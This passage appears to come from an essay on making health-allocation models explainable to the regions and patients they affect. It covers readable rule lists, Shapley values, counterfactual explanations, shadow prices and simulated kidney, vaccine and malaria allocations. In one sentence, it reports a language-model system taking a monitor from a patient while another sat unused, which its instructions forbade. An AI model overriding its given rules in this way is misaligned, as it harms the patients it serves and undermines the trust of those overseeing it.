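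Planners can see what the tree measures, so they can tell when the measure is misleading. For example, teams like to visit on market days, when crowds come, so a site's average may overstate ordinary demand. A planner who knows the market can correct for this, but someone who saw only the output of an opaque optimiser, which did slightly better in simulations, would probably miss it.

Machine learning can find such models by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for length:

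share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let Rudin's collaborators find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, much as α in the Iowa vaccine model set how many infections to accept for equality. An authority that publishes its weights should therefore publish λ too.

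A reader commenting under the Error Statistics post also notes that short trees and rule lists are easy to follow, but training the same method on slightly different data can produce quite different rules. This may not matter if the rule is used only for prediction, but it is more troubling when an authority offers the rule as its justification, because a region that receives fewer doses could ask why its share should depend on which data happened to be sampled. A ministry can test for this by retraining the model on many random samples of its data and checking how often each region's share changes.

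### Rules written by a language model

Writing good rules by hand takes time and expertise. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose them. Their method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such programs can be good at rationing a resource over time, but they usually choose an action without giving a reason. In this method, every action must be based on a written rule, the "bottleneck" of the title.

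One of their test problems is when to issue public heat warnings, given a limited number for the season. Each decision has six steps:

1. Software describes the situation in words, for instance that four warnings remain and the heat index is 107°F. A language model writes a few lines about what matters.
2. The language model proposes five rules, each with a reason for it and a note on why it applies now. One such rule was to issue a warning above 105°F if three or more remained.
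3. A small neural network, the selector, converts the situation and the rules into numbers, gives each rule a probability and draws one.
4. The language model reads the chosen rule and picks an action, in this case issuing the warning.
5. The language model writes a short explanation. It also answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the rule alone is enough to work out the best action, whether it is detailed enough for the situation, and whether it fits the action taken.
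6. The selector receives a reward that combines the simulated health result with the proportion of "yes" answers, and over many rounds it learns to pick rules that do well on both.

Tec and colleagues tried this in three simulated health settings, using a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. One setting was heat warnings, where the reward was a reduction in hospital admissions. The other two were maternity wards with five wireless monitors. One ward was based on patients' vital signs from a hospital in Mbarara, Uganda, and the other on records from a hospital in Boston. Each arriving mother had to get a monitor, even if that meant taking one from another patient.

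After 2,000 training steps, the rule-based method beat a standard reinforcement learning program with the same amount of training in all three settings. It also beat a language model that chose actions by reasoning, without a selector. When the standard program had 100,000 steps, 50 times as many, it did better than the rule-based method on both wards, but not on heat warnings. Removing the three questions from the reward for heat warnings left the health results about the same or slightly better, but the chosen rules became vaguer. In that setting, rewarding clear rules therefore worsened health results at most slightly.

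About 40 people also compared the method's explanations with those of the language model reasoning alone, and most preferred the rule-based ones. This result is hard to interpret because the two programs sometimes made different decisions. In Tec and colleagues' sample case, one explanation is for a decision to take a monitor from a patient while another monitor sits unused, which the instructions forbade. People may have preferred the other explanation because it was for a better decision.

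The method is only partly readable by Rudin's standard. An official can read the chosen rule but can't see why the selector preferred it to the other four, and the language model that turns the rule into an action is also opaque. The final explanation comes after the action, so it is the kind Rudin distrusts.

Another difficulty for regional shares is that the rule can change with every decision. A ministry might favour regions with rising admissions in March and regions with few hospitals in April. South would get a clear reason each time but could still lose under both rules without knowing why the ministry had switched. Readable rules can also be objectionable. One rule the language model proposed for the wards was to take monitors from the patients who had improved least. A ministry could avoid both problems by asking the language model for rules before the season starts and having officials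 choose one to publish and keep.

### The case for testing first

People expect experts to explain their recommendations, and in some fields experts can. An engineer can say why a bridge will hold because engineers understand nearly all the causes involved. London argues that medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors were right to use both drugs because there was good evidence that they helped.

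Treatments based on convincing explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene supplements would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them in a large trial got more cancers. London thinks test results are usually better evidence than theories when knowledge of causes is this patchy. In such cases, choosing a less accurate model because people can read it puts patients at risk, and supporters of that choice need to show what patients gain in return. Knowledge of epidemics seems patchy too, since South's estimate of 2 depends on behaviour, immunity and hospital care that nobody fully understands.

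Holm, citing London, sets out the Validation View, which holds that doctors may rely on an opaque system once it has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam defended this view in 2021 in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In a passage quoted by Error Statistics, they point out that scientists still disagree about how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, but know from many randomised trials that it is a safe and effective painkiller. They want developers to test AI systems on as many different populations as possible and to check that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. They also complain that added explanations come with no guarantee of performance.

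The more careful defenders of testing want evidence of more than accuracy. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* also calls for impact studies, which assess whether a model improves the decisions people make with it. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, July 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the apparent benefit of added explanations "fool's gold" and say that regulators should look at how a system performs in the hands of its intended users. Medicine itself often does not meet this standard. Babic and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices by a route that requires a developer to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

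The case for testing has a philosophical basis in computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. The philosopher Juan Durán and his colleagues apply this to computer models. They look for signs of reliability in checks on the code and its fit with data, whether results hold when assumptions change, the model's past successes and failures, and expert judgement. A ministry could do all of this without interpreting the forecasting model's inner workings. It could solve a small version of its problem exactly and compare the answer with the shortcut's, rerun the model on earlier waves, and vary each region's estimate within its margin of error. The last check would show an official near-ties like the one Feng and colleagues found.

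### Accurate for the wrong reason

Rudin and London disagree most sharply about models that make good predictions for bad reasons. In one case, a neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in its training records, because doctors had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Researchers noticed it because a readable model trained on the same data contained the same rule.

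London replies that the network was accurate about what it predicted, which was the risk of death under usual care. London's remedy is to restrict each model to the exact use for which it has been tested. A forecast of regional need could go wrong similarly. If the ministry had been sending extra medical teams to South, deaths there would be low, and a forecast trained on those deaths would show little need for vaccine. Under London's restriction, the ministry could not use this forecast to allocate doses until someone had tested it for that purpose. The restriction is sound, but such a test takes time and may expose people to harm, while reading a model takes little effort and can reveal the fault beforehand.

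Testing a model can reveal errors that are not apparent from reading it. Van de Klundert and colleagues simulated the allocation of donor kidneys in the United States using a standard and fairly readable formula for survival after a transplant. The formula overestimated survival for Black patients and underestimated it for Asian Americans, so a policy of maximising predicted survival gave Black patients a better chance of a kidney and Asian Americans a worse one. Nobody could have found these errors without comparing the formula's predictions with what had happened to the patients.

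A full trial of an allocation model is much harder to run than a drug trial. Drug trials can enrol thousands of patients, but a country may have only a dozen regions. Infections also spread between regions, so the doses one region receives affect results in its neighbours. A new disease has no earlier waves to test the model against. The allocation of routine supplies is easier to study because the same decision recurs, and Sierra Leone's system for essential medicines has field results. Even a successful trial shows only how a system performed under that trial's conditions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that rigorous clinical validation cannot by itself prevent people from losing control of healthcare AI systems.

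### An exception for rationing

Babic and colleagues generally prefer trials to explanations, but make an exception for fair allocation. Where there are "overarching concerns of justice", they favour transparency in advance, even if some accuracy is lost. Van de Klundert and colleagues quote a shortened form of this passage and take it as a reason against using the least explainable models for family planning visits and kidneys.

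Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts how badly damaged each patient's kidneys are and uses the predictions to decide who is eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. They write that the best standard in such cases is to use readable models from the outset, with procedures and reasons settled beforehand. The shortened quotation omits this recommendation, so someone who saw only that version might think it enough to publish a description of an opaque model. Babic and colleagues call the accuracy lost by using readable models "the price we pay for procedural fairness", but they say only that we "may" prefer to accept this loss, and they don't say how much would be too much.

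They contrast the dialysis case with software that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, where they think accuracy matters a lot and understanding matters less. They don't explain the difference at length, but one clear difference is that everyone involved wants the heartbeat patient to get a correct reading, and giving her one takes nothing from other patients. A dialysis score that admits one patient turns another away. South is in the same position as the patient turned away, and telling either of them that the system performs well on average does not answer their complaint.

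Van de Klundert and colleagues add that strong evidence of both effectiveness and equity can reduce the need for explanation. But people disagree on how to measure equity, which weakens this argument. The US committee and the Iowa modellers had to choose between several defensible ideas of equity, and anyone running a trial would have to choose one first.

### Whether a trial can validate a value judgement

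A drug trial works because the people involved agree on the outcome they want, such as less pain or longer survival. Even if the ministry could try its four plans many times in identical countries, and the results confirmed every estimate, the best plan would still depend on which outcome the ministry had chosen to measure.

| Plan | Deaths averted | Older residents vaccinated in the worst-covered region |
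|---|---|---|
| Maximise deaths averted | 510 | 0% |
| Maximise, with a floor of 20,000 per region | 490 | 14% |
| Pro rata | 450 | 36% |
| By number of older residents | 410 | 50% |

The plans' ranking by deaths averted is the exact reverse of their ranking by coverage in the worst-covered region. Even a perfect trial would not settle whether guaranteeing the minimum coverage level is worth 20 lives.

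Holm makes a similar point about individual patients. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know what the patient values as well as what is likely to happen. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah who would find one treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about. A system's predictions, however accurate, can't establish how bad that would be for her. Hannah can say what she values and refuse the treatment, but South's residents may disagree with one another about what matters, and they can't refuse a plan that gives them nothing.

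Defenders of testing can point out that approving a drug also requires value judgements. Regulators must decide how many side effects a benefit is worth, and nobody concludes from this that trials are useless. Trials can also settle part of the dispute over the floor. A minister may defend the floor by predicting that it will keep South's clinics open, and that reason fails if a trial shows that they would stay open anyway. But no trial result would count against the claim that no region should be left with nothing, because it isn't a prediction. A survey could measure how many people agree with that claim, although a majority might also agree to a plan that treats South unfairly.

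Testing therefore suits the estimates of 4, 3 and 2, but the objective, weights and constraints are choices that the ministry must be able to state and defend. Forecasts also involve some choices, because whoever trains one decides what it should predict and which errors matter most. A forecast can be accurate on average and still rank two regions in the wrong order, so a ministry that relies on an opaque forecast should publish the forecast's past errors for each region.

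Rudin's weaker proposal is that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. The ministry could then work out how many more people would die if it switched to a readable forecast, which would help it decide whether to keep the black box. If three more people would die, a minister could say openly whether being able to show South the whole calculation was worth three lives.

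## The view that explanations can be added after the decision

If switching to a readable forecast would lead to three more deaths, the ministry could keep the opaque one and explain its results to South afterwards. The main attraction of adding explanations afterwards is that an authority can keep the most accurate model. It can also tailor the explanation of an allocation to an epidemiologist, a minister or a losing region. An epidemiologist who sees which inputs lowered a forecast may spot a wrong figure. South's director can contest the allocation more easily after learning which figures counted against the region and how wrong they would have to be to change its share.

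Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer Rudin and other critics. They accept that added explanations only approximate what an opaque model does. But they argue that doctors can use an approximation to predict how the output would change if a patient's data changed, and so judge how much weight to give it. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with help from an AI system, and were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. They also cite experiments in which explanations didn't help or made decisions worse. They don't regard added explanations as a complete solution, and would combine them with information about who designed a system, how reliable it is and what its designers did to prevent bias.

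Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people rely on human experts, even though experts' explanations often differ from how they really reached a judgement. They acknowledge a limit to this comparison in a footnote about a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about his or her own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if the ministry blamed South's lack of refrigerators, South could buy some and still get no more doses. An explanation added after the decision must at least be right about what would change the result, and some popular methods have failed tests of this.

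South's director might ask three questions about the plan with a floor, and each calls for a different method.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is South's forecast 2 when the average is 3? | Feature attribution | Recent incidence −0.8, prior immunity −0.5, age structure +0.3 |
| What would have had to differ for South to get more than its floor? | Counterfactual explanation | South's forecast would have had to exceed East's 3 |
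| What does South's floor cost? | Shadow price | One averted death per 1,000 doses, or 20 in all |

Only the counterfactual and the shadow price concern the allocation itself. Analysts usually use feature attribution to explain the forecast that goes into the optimiser. If the ministry had 200,000 doses instead of 150,000, South would get 40,000 instead of 20,000, but the explanation of South's forecast would be the same.

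### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

The most common form of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between South's forecast and the average forecast.

Suppose the forecast has three inputs: recent incidence (new cases relative to population), prior immunity, and age structure, meaning how old the older residents are. An analyst starts with none of South's data, when the best guess is the average of 3, then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how the forecast moves. An input's effect can depend on which inputs came before it, so the analyst averages over every possible order. The contribution of input i is

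φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! × (n − |K| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(K with i) − v(K) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, K is a set of inputs that does not include i, |K| is the number of inputs in K, and v(K) is the average forecast when only the inputs in K are known. The sum runs over every possible K. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in K come before i, and the second is the change in the average forecast when input i is added to K.

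These invented figures give the contributions in the table above:

| South's inputs known | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Incidence | 2.0 |
| Immunity | 2.3 |
| Age | 3.3 |
| Incidence and immunity | 1.7 |
| Incidence and age | 2.3 |
| Immunity and age | 2.6 |
| All three | 2.0 |

Incidence lowers the forecast by 1.0 if it is added before immunity, but by only 0.6 if it is added after. The two inputs overlap, since a region where many people have already had the disease tends to have fewer new cases. Each case accounts for three of the six possible orders, so the contribution of incidence is the average, −0.8. Immunity lowers the forecast by 0.7 or 0.3, so its contribution is −0.5, and age raises the forecast by 0.3 in every order. The contributions add up to −1.0, the whole gap between 3 and 2. Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, so South can check that the ministry has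 not left anything out.

South could use the list to decide what to investigate first. Suppose its main laboratory had closed for a fortnight, which made its incidence look too low. If the ministry discarded the incidence figure, South's forecast would rise only to 2.6, less than adding back the 0.8 would suggest, because the immunity figure would still lower it. South would still be behind East, and would have to discredit both figures to reach 3.3 and overtake it. South could not have worked this out from the contributions alone.

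### Uses in vaccine priority and access

*CovidXAI* (2022) presents a prototype web application for deciding who should get a COVID-19 vaccine first. A machine learning model uses 24 factors to classify each user as low, medium or high risk, and the application shows how much each factor affected the result. The better of the two models the developers tried was 87 per cent accurate on its training data, which is weak evidence of how well it would classify anyone else. The display could help a user notice a mistaken entry, but it doesn't explain why high-risk people should go first, or how many doses a region with many of them should receive.

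A master's project at MIT comes closer to regional allocation. In *Incorporating Equity into Vaccine Access*, Schumm and Tagorti (2023) scored each US county on its highest COVID-19 vaccination rate and how many weeks the county took to reach it, with lower scores for higher rates reached sooner. They then tried to predict the scores from social and geographic data. A linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, explained 14 per cent of the variation between counties, or 15 per cent when some inputs could interact. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, explained 69 per cent.

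This kind of gain makes added explanations attractive. It also seems to count against Rudin's claim that black boxes often have no advantage on data in tables, though Schumm and Tagorti compared XGBoost only with linear regression, not with the rule lists and short trees that Rudin recommends. Those models can capture some interactions that a weighted sum misses.

Shapley values showed which inputs drove the predictions. Two stood out nationally: the proportion of residents who were American Indian or Alaska Native, and the proportion without health insurance. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, long commutes worsened the predicted score by 0.11, while the number of older residents improved it by 0.08. Within the county, the density of medical facilities mattered for one small area of Cambridge but not for another. A health department could use this to decide where to consider opening a clinic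 and where to look for other obstacles.

An explanation added after the decision would need to be cautious. Vaccination data were available only for whole counties, so Schumm and Tagorti checked their predictions for smaller areas by combining them into county averages. Those averages were off by a mean of 0.37, more than three times the contribution of commuting in Middlesex. The researchers also assumed that differences in vaccination came from differences in access, and left out people's reluctance to be vaccinated. If residents of a county distrusted the vaccine, the model might attribute their low uptake to a lack of insurance. Shapley values show which inputs a model relied on, and an official who mistakes those inputs for causes could pay for the wrong remedy.

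Researchers are now using the same combination of methods on much larger datasets. In *Prediction of COVID-19 hospitalisation, ICU admission or death following ChAdOx1 vaccination*, Thakur, Meza-Torres and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost and Shapley values to find what predicts severe COVID-19 after two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The English medical records they analysed came from a database covering over 19 million people. The results concern who is at risk, and someone would still have to decide how to use them to share out doses.

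### What would have had to differ

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced counterfactual explanations for machine learning. In a typical case, a rejected loan applicant learns that a salary 1,500 euros higher would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) extends the idea to optimisers like the ministry's, in which each dose adds a fixed amount to the total. In one of its examples, a district wants to know why it was left out of a plan for new health centres. In another, a supplier passed over by the World Food Programme's optimiser wants to know how far it must cut its price.

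They distinguish three kinds of counterfactual. Under the plan that maximises deaths averted without a floor, South's answers would be:

- **Weak:** at least one of the best plans gives South doses. This happens when South's forecast reaches exactly 3, but East is then tied with South, and the software might still send everything to East.
- **Strong:** every best plan gives South doses. This requires a forecast above 3, by however little.
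- **Relative:** a plan that is nearly the best gives South what it wants. If the ministry would accept 500 averted deaths instead of 510, South could have 20,000 doses with a forecast of 2.5.

The relative version is probably the most useful to South, because it accounts for the ministry's flexibility. If the ministry would accept 490 averted deaths, South's forecast would not need to change. South would know that it was getting nothing because the ministry was unwilling to give up 20 averted deaths. Relative counterfactuals are also the easiest to compute, taking about as long as solving the original problem.

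Several counterfactuals can be true at once. South would also have received doses if East's forecast had been below 2, or if the ministry had had more than 160,000 doses. Someone has to choose which figures to treat as changeable, and the choice affects whom South blames. If the ministry mentions only the supply, South may blame the manufacturer. If it mentions only East's forecast, South has a reason to dispute East's data.

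Kurtz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can help people negotiate, since a supplier who learns the winning price can offer it. This works less well for regions, because South could raise its forecast by letting its outbreak get worse, which nobody should encourage. The threshold is more useful for judging an appeal. South needs its forecast to rise by more than 1, so correcting the incidence figure would not be enough by itself. Kurtz and colleagues also describe work by Alexandre Forel and others that looks for counterfactuals in the data behind a forecast. With such a method, South could learn directly what its incidence would have had to be for the recommendation to change.

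An official can use counterfactuals to check a surprising plan before signing it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) proposes this for users who get an unexpected result from an optimiser, and looks for the smallest change in the data that would produce the result they expected. If South's forecast were 2.95, the official would learn that a correction of just over 0.05 could move tens of thousands of doses, and would have good reason to recheck the data. When the necessary change is tiny or zero, Kurtz and colleagues recommend giving further reasons from criteria outside the model. A ministry that chose East in a near-tie would have to explain what else favoured East.

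Counterfactuals are much harder to find when decisions are yes-or-no or involve whole numbers, such as which districts get a clinic. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) develops exact methods, but they work only on small problems. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) offer a faster approximate method in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*. With this method, a district might learn that it would have got a health facility if its population had been 10 per cent larger.

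The method was tested on two sets of 50 problems about where to place facilities, and in each set it found no counterfactual for 9 problems. For the rest, nobody could calculate the smallest possible change, so nobody could check how close the method's answers came to it. A district told that it needed a change of 10 per cent might therefore have needed only 6 per cent, and could drop an appeal that it would have won. The method also can't prove that no counterfactual exists, so a district that gets no answer can't conclude that its case was hopeless.

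### What a constraint costs

A constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable total changes when the limit moves by one unit. In the plan with a floor, the shadow price of supply is 3 averted deaths per 1,000 doses, because extra doses would go to East. The shadow price of South's floor is one averted death per 1,000 doses, the difference between East's 3 and South's 2. The limit set by the number of older residents in East has a shadow price of zero, because East doesn't have enough doses for all of them.

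This is the explanation a minister most needs, because it quantifies a choice the minister has to defend. But a shadow price holds only over a limited range. Suppose the minister considers a higher floor for all three regions. Up to 45,000 doses, each increase of 1,000 moves doses from East to South, and the plan averts one fewer death. At 45,000 East is down to the floor too, so each further increase of 1,000 takes 2,000 doses from North and gives 1,000 each to East and South. The plan then averts 8 fewer deaths in North and 5 more in the other two regions, a net loss of 3. Raising the floor from 20,000 to 50,000 turns the plan into pro rata allocation and averts 40 fewer deaths in total. A minister who relied on the original shadow price would have expected 30 fewer.

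When the floor is exactly 45,000, the price is 1 for lowering it and 3 for raising it, and the software may report either. Fellahi (2026) warns in *pyoptexplain* that different optimisation programs can return different prices for the same problem, or a meaningless zero. Fellahi's software withholds any figure it can't support and can rerun a model with changed limits. Rerunning the ministry's model with floors of 44,000 and 46,000 would show both prices. Specialists need this kind of help too. Fellahi cites a study of fifteen people who develop optimisation models, in which the researchers likened the optimisation program to a "magical box" that is powerful and trusted but opaque.

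Rerunning the model also works for yes-or-no decisions, where ordinary shadow prices may be unavailable. Kurtz and colleagues suggest forcing the optimiser to open a health centre in the district that complained, then reporting how much access falls across the country. They recommend using this method alongside counterfactuals, partly because it is usually much easier to compute.

Analysts can also approximate the optimiser itself with simple formulas, one for each region's share. If they fit the formulas separately, the results can break the optimiser's limits. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives a small example with two quantities and a limit of 10, where separately fitted formulas gave quantities that used about 11.7, 17 per cent over the limit. A ministry that explained its plan this way might appear to be handing out more doses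 than it had. The paper's method fits the formulas together and penalises them for breaking the limits.

Even so, simple formulas work poorly for the three regions. Under the plan with a floor, raising South's forecast from 2 to 2.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 brings South another 50,000 doses. In a formula fitted to forecasts near the current one, the forecast would appear to have no effect on South's share.

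*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) notes that people often need training to understand mathematical explanations of this kind. Some researchers have proposed using language models to put them into ordinary words. An official could explain the floor without a language model: "Moving 1,000 doses from East to South saves two people in South and loses three in East." This shows both regions what they would gain or lose. It is also as short as "Each 1,000 doses we guarantee South costs one life elsewhere, on balance", which is misleading because South gains two lives and East loses three.

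### Explaining a plan that people reject

None of these methods explains why the ministry chose to maximise deaths averted. Goerigk and colleagues point out that modelling the same problem with different objectives and constraints can produce different optimal solutions, so calling a plan optimal can give a false sense that it has been explained.

One case that Kurtz and colleagues use to argue for better explanations also shows how much can depend on the plan itself. Boston's public schools used an optimiser to propose new bus routes and start times that would have saved 12 million dollars a year and cut the proportion of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 per cent. But the plan would have changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools, typically by an hour, and the district dropped it after strong opposition from communities that stood to lose. A counterfactual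 explanation could have told those families what would have had to be different for their school to keep its hours, but they might have opposed the change just as strongly.

When Netherlands Railways introduced an optimised timetable in 2006, staff objected that the first versions of their work schedules were boring, with much the same duties every day. They accepted a later version after the planners explained it better and also changed the model to take account of the complaint.

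## What simpler models give up in health and fairness

An authority that keeps an opaque model and adds explanations afterwards assumes that a readable model would do noticeably worse. Researchers can test this assumption by running both on the same problem, as *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* does for the family planning visits in Uganda and the donor kidneys in the United States. Van de Klundert and colleagues found much less of a trade-off among explainability, health and equity than they had expected.

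### Village visits in Uganda

For Uganda, they measured health benefits in couple-years of protection, each a year of contraception for one couple. To measure equity, they recalculated the total with 1.5 times the weight on young clients and on people who had difficulty getting contraception elsewhere.

The opaque method, an optimiser that searched for the best set of visit frequencies, did best on both measures. The short decision tree based on average clients per visit came within 1 per cent of it on both. For a single team, that gap is at most roughly what the team achieves in two working days a year. Visiting every site equally often would be even easier to explain, but it did poorly, presumably because teams spent as many days at quiet sites as at busy ones. The schedules teams actually followed, based on records of more than 20,000 visits, were often far from optimal too.

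The equity result is less reassuring than the health result because a weighted total goes up whenever teams reach more young clients, wherever they live. A plan can therefore score well while a small, remote village gets only two visits a year. Planners would have to check the least-visited sites separately to find out whether they fare worse under the tree than under the optimiser.

### Donor kidneys in the United States

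Van de Klundert and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how long a transplanted kidney will last. A Cox model, the standard type of formula behind the current US system, starts from a baseline risk and adjusts it for each characteristic of the patient and donor. A survival tree is a single decision tree, and a random survival forest combines many, which makes it hard to follow. All three used data on transplants from 2011 to 2013, with results up to 2018.

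The three models predicted about equally well. Given two patients, the Cox model and the forest each picked the one whose kidney would last longer 61 per cent of the time and the tree 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The researchers then simulated 30 years of allocation. Each kidney went to the compatible patient with the longest predicted survival, and ties went to whoever had waited longest. For comparison, they simulated a policy of always giving the kidney to the patient who had waited longest. The table gives the percentage of patients in the four largest ethnic groups who received a kidney.

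| Basis for choosing the patient | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian | Recipients' average wait, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 68.8 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 237 |
| Survival tree | 58.7 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 1,279 |
| Random survival forest | 58.6 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 587 |
| Longest wait | 58.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 1,253 |

Like the Cox model, the forest overestimated Black patients' five-year survival by about 7 percentage points on average, yet it put their chance of receiving a kidney more than 11 points below White patients' instead of above it. The prediction scores did not reveal this gap. The forest associated long survival with characteristics more common among White patients than among Hispanic or Indigenous patients. Van de Klundert and colleagues suggest that this may reflect existing inequalities, such as White patients joining the waiting list at an earlier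 stage of disease.

The tree produced no significant differences between ethnic groups because it used so little information about patients that many of them tied, and the kidney then went to whoever had waited longest. Its results are almost identical to those in the bottom row. Something similar could happen with a point score for regions. If 50 districts can score only 1, 2, 3 or 4, many will tie, and the ministry's tie-breaking rule will decide much of the allocation. The ministry should publish that rule along with the score.

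The Cox model estimated that kidneys would last 2,579 days on average under the policy of choosing by waiting time and 2,677 days, about 4 per cent longer, under the policy of maximising survival. The forest's plan had a higher figure, 2,977 days, but each model's figure appears to come from its own predictions. The tree's figure was 2,825 days, even though its plan was nearly the same as choosing by waiting time. The simulations therefore don't establish whether kidneys would last longer under the forest's plan.

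Both cases are simulations, and the kidney data are more than a decade old. The forest was the only opaque machine-learning model in the study, since the Ugandan case used an optimiser for comparison. Van de Klundert and colleagues acknowledge that other opaque models may do better. Their results are good evidence that a readable model can match an opaque one, but they are not good evidence that it usually will.

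### Why the difference can be small

Many health outcomes depend on things that nobody records. If a patient's records contain little about what will make a transplant fail, a more complicated model can't predict the failure much better than a simple one. This fits Rudin's claim that black boxes often have no advantage on data in tables.

The difference can also be small when an outcome is easier to predict. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* describes a model for planning how many patients to offer a kidney to at once. Cutting its inputs to a short list that clinicians would recognise lowered its score for ranking cases correctly only from 0.869 to 0.863. People can check a model's data more easily when it has fewer inputs, though the model itself isn't necessarily readable.

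Rough estimates of benefit are also usually good enough for allocation. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) consider an authority that can treat only some of M groups, such as counties, and wants to choose those that would benefit most. Suppose it will accept a total benefit that is a fraction ε below the best possible. The standard method estimates every group's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within about ε, which takes a number of observations proportional to M/ε². Casacuberta and Hardt prove that estimates to within about √ε are usually enough, and these take a number proportional to M/ε. For a plan within 1 per cent of the best, the estimates can be off by roughly 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the authority needs about a hundredth as many observations.

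This works because even a rough estimate is enough to place a group that is far above or below the cut-off. Groups close to the cut-off are easy to confuse, but they benefit by similar amounts, so confusing them reduces the total benefit only slightly. In data from five real trials, the method needed even fewer observations than the theory predicted. A readable forecast that is somewhat less accurate than an opaque one may therefore lead to a plan that is nearly as good.

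A simpler model that is nearly as good overall may still be much worse for one region. When East and South are nearly tied, even a small error can move all of East's 90,000 doses to South.

The result has exceptions. Mistakes do significant harm when many groups lie at a moderate distance from the cut-off, near enough to be put on the wrong side but far enough away for the error to matter. Casacuberta and Hardt give a test that an authority can run on its rough estimates, which either confirms that a plan is close to the best or indicates that more data may be needed. They also assume that treating one group does not affect another, which is often false for infectious diseases.

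### Simple and optimised rules for regions

Simulations that include the spread of disease between regions give mixed results. Tennant, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness and equity of vaccination strategies against Rift Valley fever*, modelled a livestock vaccine on the four islands of the Comoros archipelago, where traders move animals between islands. They compared pro rata allocation with two other plans, one that averted the most infections overall and one that did the most for the island that benefited least. The table shows their median estimates, in per cent, with enough vaccine for 5 per cent of the animals each year.

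| | Grande Comore | Mohéli | Anjouan | Mayotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata: share of doses | 61 | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| Maximising: share of doses | 6 | 16 | 72 | 4 |
| Maximising: infections averted | 4 | 17 | 77 | 56 |
| Equity-focused: share of doses | 60 | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| Equity-focused: infections averted | 9 | 20 | 21 | 46 |

When vaccine was scarcest, the maximising plan averted 14.8 per cent of infections across all the islands, and pro rata allocation averted 12.0 per cent. With enough vaccine for 30 per cent of the animals, the maximising plan averted 63.8 per cent and pro rata allocation 58.0 per cent. Pro rata allocation gave up a fifth of the achievable benefit at the lower supply and about a tenth at the higher. The maximising plan was also hard to explain to people on the islands, because the island it prioritised changed from Anjouan at the lower supply to Grande Comore at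 the higher, where Grande Comore received 72 per cent of the doses.

The equity-focused plan averted more infections than pro rata allocation at every level of supply, and its shares hardly changed across those levels. A ministry could publish the four percentages before knowing how much vaccine it would have, and each island could check its doses with one multiplication. An island that wanted to know why its percentage was right would still need an explanation of the complicated simulation that produced it.

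In other cases the simplest rule did best. Evans, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging spatial structure to design spatially-targeted malaria interventions at the community-scale*, simulated malaria control in a district of Madagascar with 195 small communities. They compared plans that sprayed a similar number of homes. Spraying 30 per cent of homes in every community averted 35 per cent of uncomplicated cases in children under five. Spraying 60 per cent of homes in selected communities averted 19 to 20 per cent, whether planners chose the communities by past incidence, distance from a clinic or how central they were.

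Equal treatment did well here but poorly in Uganda, perhaps because malaria was common throughout this district, while some Ugandan sites had few clients. It also required much more travel. The combined distance from the district hospital to the communities was about 12,500 kilometres, compared with 4,800 under the plan that favoured central communities. A district short of vehicles might have to accept that plan, although it was less effective.

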